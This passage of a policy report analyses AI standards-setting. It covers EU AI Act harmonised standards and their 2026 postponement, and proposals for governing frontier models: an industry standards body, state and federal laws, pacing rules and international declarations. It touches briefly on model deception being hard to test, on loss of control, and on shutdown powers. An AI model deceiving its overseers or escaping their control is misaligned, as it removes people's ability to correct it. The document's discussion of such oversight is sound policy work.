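Smith points out that the Commission is asking for standards in areas that have no state of the art. Committees normally write down what good engineers already do, so in these areas they have to invent some of those practices themselves.

Even "accuracy" means different things for different AI systems. A system that finds tumours in scans can miss a tumour or report one that isn't there, while a translation system can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. JTC 21 is therefore writing a standard for measuring computer vision, and ISO and IEC are writing another for language systems. The computer vision standard also needs a companion document that defines the tasks, because experts use different names for the same task.

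#### Choices about rights

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women have the required qualification. A screening tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A tool that selects 40% of each group has to reject 100 qualified men and accept 100 unqualified women. Engineers can measure both results precisely, but those measurements don't determine which result is fair. The answer may depend on why fewer women have the qualification and whether the job really needs it.

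Standards committees often avoid such choices by leaving them to the company. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. This makes it easier for committees to agree, and unelected experts arguably shouldn't decide how much discrimination is tolerable. But two companies could follow the same standard and accept very different risks, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001.

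#### Models inside other products

A company that builds its screening tool on another company's general-purpose model has to show that its data are suitable, but it may never have seen most of the data that trained the model. The dataset standard will apply to the tool and the code of practice applies to the model's developer, but neither guarantees that the toolmaker gets the information it needs.

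A regulated product that uses AI, such as a medical device, has to meet both its own product law and the AI Act, each with its own standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, directs the Commission to request further standards or similar documents to help companies that face both sets of rules. These new documents are supposed to build on the AI standards, most of which don't exist yet.

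### The postponement

The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026), duties for stand-alone systems, such as the screening tool, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun. It also removed machinery, including most robots, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

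#### The case for waiting

Without standards, the maker of the screening tool has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. It could spend a year testing the tool and then find that the standard, once published, requires a different method. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to defend its own approach, but a firm with 20 employees may have to leave the market.

According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that its members must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the duties apply. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year between the standards being finished and the duties starting.

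#### The case against waiting

ANEC replies that harmonised standards are voluntary and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations". It argues that companies in other regulated fields already work while standards evolve, and that the risks to consumers exist now. The European consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay.

People have some protection in the meantime. Bans on certain manipulative systems, rules for general-purpose models and most transparency duties already apply, as do older laws on discrimination and personal data. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool can still sue the employer. But the postponed duties include keeping logs and technical documentation, which could be the applicant's best evidence.

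The delay can also last longer than 16 months for some products. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A screening tool that is first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner, depending on what authorities consider a significant change.

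ANEC is right about the law, and the companies are right about duties that depend on a test. The legislators postponed all the duties together, when they could have delayed only the requirements on accuracy, bias and robustness until standards were ready. A company doesn't need an agreed measure of bias to keep logs, document its system or give a trained person the power to overrule it, so those duties could have started in August 2026.

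The Commission estimated that the new dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. There is no matching estimate of the harm to people, because the Commission considered the amendments technical and did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

#### Could it happen again?

The Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, and no later than the current dates. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. That was wise, because companies with experts on the committee could otherwise have delayed the duties by slowing the drafting.

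A fixed date doesn't guarantee that the standards will arrive in time. Before the postponement became law, several were expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of April 2027 would gain legal effect at the end of July, four months before the duties begin. Companies could then ask for another postponement with the same arguments.

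### Faster instruments

The EU has quicker ways to give companies detailed rules, but each gives up some consent, legal force or both.

| Instrument | Speed | Who agrees to it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | 41 months for the first one | National standards bodies, after a public enquiry | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Under a year is possible | Its drafters and the companies that sign | Helps signatories show compliance, but gives no presumption |
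| Official guidelines | Potentially a few months | The Commission | Not binding |
| Common specifications | Probably faster than a standard | The Commission and member states | Presumption of conformity, and companies must justify any departure |
| Technical report | Faster in principle | The standards committee | None |
| Stable standard with a test annex | Slow at first, then fast | Many people for the main text, fewer for the annex | Full for the main text, uncertain for the annex |

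#### Codes of practice

The Commission began work on a code for labelling AI-generated content in November 2025. Less than nine months later, more than 180 organisations had signed a code on the Act's transparency duties, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). They had signed by 31 July 2026, just before most of those duties began.

A code can be written this quickly partly because it is voluntary. A company that dislikes the text can refuse to sign and find its own way to comply with the law, so the detailed rules may not cover the companies that most need them. The 2026 law also saved a step but weakened the codes by removing the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited.

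#### Guidelines and common specifications

The Commission can write guidelines without a committee's consent. CADE reports that the Commission was preparing some in case the standards were late. Guidelines could tell the maker of the screening tool what the Commission expects, but a court could still interpret the law differently, so they would give the company less certainty than a standard would.

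Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission writes itself when suitable standards are missing. They have at least as much legal force as a harmonised standard, and the Commission could use them when a committee keeps missing deadlines. It would still need people who know how to measure bias or robustness, though, and it blames a shortage of such people for the delay in the standards. It would also lose the objections that a public enquiry brings in. Common specifications make most sense when experts know what a standard should require but the committee can't agree on it.

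#### Technical reports

JTC 21 is writing a technical report that explains how the AI Act standards fit together but sets no requirements. BSI describes its purpose as enabling timely preparation, and the report will be much less useful if companies don't get it before the standards are finished. In December 2025 the committee expected the public enquiry in early 2026, but Portail Qualité still listed the report as under development in July 2026.

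#### A stable standard with changing tests

Standards writers could also separate the parts of a standard that age quickly from the rest. The main text could require a company to test its system before release and after every major change, keep the results and stop selling a system that fails. An annex could list the current tests, and a small expert group could revise it every six months.

If each revision takes three months from draft to publication, the tests in use would be between three and nine months old. A test that went through the same process as EN 18286 could be more than three years old when it gained legal effect.

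JTC 21 has done something similar with risk management, though mainly to save time. It set aside a catalogue of AI risks so it could finish the main standard, and now plans to publish the catalogue as a separate technical report. The committee should be able to add a newly discovered risk to that report without reopening the standard.

It is hard to give legal force to an annex of tests that changes every six months. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard after checking its text. If the citation covers the annex, the Commission has to check every new test and issue another decision. If it doesn't, a company can ignore the new tests and keep its presumption of conformity, provided the main text doesn't depend on them. The Commission could shorten its review for annexes, but a few experts would then be changing rules with legal effect every six months, with little time for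 anyone to object.

Frequent changes are also expensive for small companies. If each round of testing costs €30,000, two rounds a year cost €60,000, which is minor for a large developer but significant for a firm with 20 employees. One solution is to let a company rely for a further year on the tests that were current when it released its product, unless the experts find that a test misses a serious danger.

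This design suits frontier models better than a single detailed standard does, because their capabilities and the tests for them change quickly. The standard could begin with the duties in the code of practice that have worked, such as reporting serious incidents, while the tests stay in the annex. The Commission would first have to request the standard and, judging by the request for high-risk systems, should allow at least three years.

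## Who should write and enforce AI safety standards?

Writing safety standards for frontier models requires knowing how to test them, and enforcing the standards requires power over the developers. Few organisations have both the knowledge and the power. Most of the experts work for the developers or rely on them for access to the models, while the governments that could stop a release employ few people who can judge when to do so.

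The proposals made in 2026 involve three arrangements: the industry regulates itself, governments regulate it by law, or countries agree on international standards.

### Industry self-regulation

In July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for an American standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would update its safety tests about every three months.

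At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

The White House considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but it stalled. Li Jia's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

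The three companies decided to go ahead alone. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It had apparently not launched by early December.

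Li reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners haven't decided whether it should also test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, already does some testing, but some of the planners doubt that it has the resources for more. The planners haven't announced what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

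#### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members. It oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms.

Federal law gives FINRA much of its power. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join. FINRA drafts rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of them. FINRA inspects firms' records and can fine or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

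SAFA would have the same source of funding as FINRA but not its legal powers. A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, but a developer that left SAFA could keep releasing models unless a law or its customers required membership.

#### Where the comparison fails

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider a FINRA-style body reasonable in principle but raise five questions that the body's designers would have to settle. Nguyen and Tabassi previously held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST.

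The first is independence. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA limits this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic funded SAFA equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving. No brokerage has that much influence over FINRA, which has far more members.

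National security is a bigger problem for an AI standards body than for one that regulates brokers. A test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. Outsiders couldn't check the body's work if intelligence agencies ran it, but if it excluded those agencies, it might fail to examine abilities that matter to national security.

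The body would also need legitimacy abroad and at home. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that American allies would accept an industry-funded US body as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that tested for cyberattacks but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

Each developer now controls outsiders' access to its models and usually decides what to show them one release at a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a more generous arrangement, a pilot that the company began in November. Four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But OpenAI chose the assessors and isn't legally obliged to keep them.

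Qualified people are scarce too. According to Li, possible scientific advisers to SAFA include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The planners hadn't approached everyone on their list. Still, the overlap suggests that a body would struggle to find experts if it excluded everyone with ties to a developer.

The last question is how to measure compliance. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker took money from a client's account, but there is no equally dependable test for deception by a model.

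#### Who pays the auditor

Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping standards writing, testing infrastructure and evaluations separate. Industry could fund shared testing tools, but it should not fund decisions about what "safe" means.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this concern about money. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of nearly 500 factories for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

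The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Rechecking also works better with a pollution meter than with an uncertain AI test. But a government could easily copy the rest of the system by assigning AI auditors itself and paying them from a fund that every developer pays into.

### Public regulation

#### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The law is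 also meant to produce evidence that can inform later rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

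OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models on 20 July 2026. If a state counted the intrusion as a critical incident and the deadline ran from that day, a report would be due by 23 July under New York's rule but not until 4 August under California's. Neither deadline helps the victim directly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), also supports a duty to notify affected organisations promptly in writing.

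The fines are small. A company with $500 million in revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours, so bad publicity or a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below that threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks would avoid this problem, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

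Neither California nor New York can stop a release under these laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November that would change this in California. The state would write baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

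These recommendations aren't law yet, but the governor has signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Illinois's audits will need organisations of this kind.

A shutdown order would work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A shutdown could also cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, so the law should define in advance what counts as an emergency.

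#### Federal proposals

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers can give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The NSA's director sets the classified standard for which models qualify and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government.

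By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
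- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

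Whether a regulator can block a model or must approve it before release matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are for loss of control. An uncertain result lets the developer go ahead if the regulator has to justify a block, but can keep the model off the market if the developer needs approval. An understaffed regulator would therefore block too little under the first rule and delay too much under the second.

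OpenAI has opposed both powers in the past. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory evaluations by CAISI, but wrote that the centre's role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises the blueprint for describing that override in much more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. By September OpenAI had partly changed its position. Lehane endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills, including some that the company had previously declined to support.

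### Proposals to pace development

Rules that apply only at release don't cover models that developers use internally to build stronger ones. To address this, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI developers, and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

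If developers must wait before using each model to build the next, the delays add up and could slow development more than a review before release would. For a developer that releases a model every six months, a 30-day review delays each release by a month but leaves six months between them. A 90-day wait before building on each model would lengthen each generation to about nine months, so three years would produce four generations instead of six.

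The wait has a larger effect as AI speeds up research. If a generation took two months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in three years from 18 to about seven. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because developers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

The rule needs a definition of "much stronger". If "much stronger" meant a gain of 20% on some scale, a developer could take two steps of 15%, gain 32% in total and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period. They would also need to know which models a company's researchers were using, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside the company.

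OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of capability. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI didn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass.

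### International standards

If only one country imposed a wait, it would help developers elsewhere catch up, which is one reason the same companies also want international standards. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would share AI technology with countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Access to the technology would have given members a practical reason to comply.

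OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, is more cautious about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the work would be done through CAISI and national industry bodies, and would build on the network of government AI institutes. It would cover how to measure AI's part in building its successors, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify incidents. OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to make them law.

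Other governments asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the call's backers. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, were not among the original signatories.

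At the UN Security Council two days later, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Countries should find both easier to agree on than a common limit on capability.

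On 9 November nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, subject to independent evaluation. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration sets no penalties, and Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

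OpenAI compares its proposal to aviation, where international standards have practical force. The UN's aviation agency sets the standards but can't ground an aircraft. National authorities enforce them. The United States, for example, can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if that country supervises them poorly. Governments could similarly restrict the sale of models from countries that ignored a common standard, but that would have little effect on models that developers used only internally.

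### Objections

#### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

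The worry has some basis. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee that writes European AI standards. It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while only about one in ten represented civil society. People also move from policy research to AI companies and government. According to Singer and colleagues, two contributors to their report on California's law have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state agency that receives incident reports.

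These figures show that companies have opportunities to influence the rules, but not how often they succeed. The Commission's review of the cybersecurity draft led to a full rewrite, so having companies on the European committee didn't guarantee that the draft would be accepted.

Sacks's charge applies better to SAFA than to Amodei's plan. SAFA's founders would pay for the body that judged them, whereas Amodei would let the government put evaluators inside Anthropic and block its training runs. Anthropic might still benefit if the rules cost its smaller rivals more, but a government can limit that advantage by exempting those rivals. Rejecting all regulation would leave companies in control, because each developer would continue to write its own rules.

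#### Open models

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will make it harder for developers of open models to compete or to help write the standards. Li reports that Meta and many open-model developers aren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but that SAFA's rules could cover them later.

How much this matters will depend largely on how the rules define "frontier". Open models have been only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A fixed capability threshold will soon subject open developers to rules that their larger competitors helped write. If the rules instead cover only the best models of the day, an open model that reaches the same dangerous capability a few months later will be exempt.

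A fixed threshold is better for safety because a model can still help an attacker after a stronger one exists. Such a threshold also makes it more important for open-model developers to have a vote on the standards and free access to the tests. Hassabis's plan would give them seats on the board, and Lehane agrees that frontier rules shouldn't become a general policy against open models. Because developers can't withdraw an open model after release, it is reasonable to require stronger evidence of safety before release than for a closed model.

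#### Slower progress

Regulation can delay or prevent useful work. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the EU's data protection law led about a third of apps to leave Google's store and halved the number of new ones. The law applied to developers of every size, many of whom couldn't afford lawyers.

The American laws and proposals mostly target a handful of rich companies, so they should do less damage of this kind. Workplace inspections in California did not detectably reduce jobs or sales, though inspecting workplaces is only loosely comparable to regulating AI. Delaying a model that helps design medicines by a month would still be a loss, and a 90-day wait for every generation of models would be a larger one. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science", while the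 developers who want to slow down consider the risk serious enough to accept that loss.

### Who should do what?

| | Industry body, as planned | Public regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | Low, because they would found and probably fund it | Higher, but politicians may interfere | Depends on who pays for it and which countries lead it |
| Access to models | Good while members cooperate | A law can guarantee it | Mostly through national governments |
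| Expertise | Strongest | Limited by pay and hiring | Can combine several countries' institutes |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None in California or New York, but all three federal proposals include it | None proposed |

No single body does well on all four criteria, so it makes sense to divide the work. Developers' engineers should help draft the tests, because few other people know how the models fail. A public authority should approve the standards, guarantee auditors access and decide whether to stop a release. The authority needs enough money to hire people who can challenge the companies' experts. International work should begin with common measurements and incident reports, which countries can agree on without giving up control of their own industries.

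The United States could use SAFA in this way without adopting its standards automatically. Like the European Commission, a federal regulator could give legal effect only to the standards that protect the public well enough. Until Congress creates such a regulator, SAFA could become more credible by publishing all its test results, including those that embarrass its founders, and by letting someone else choose the auditors.
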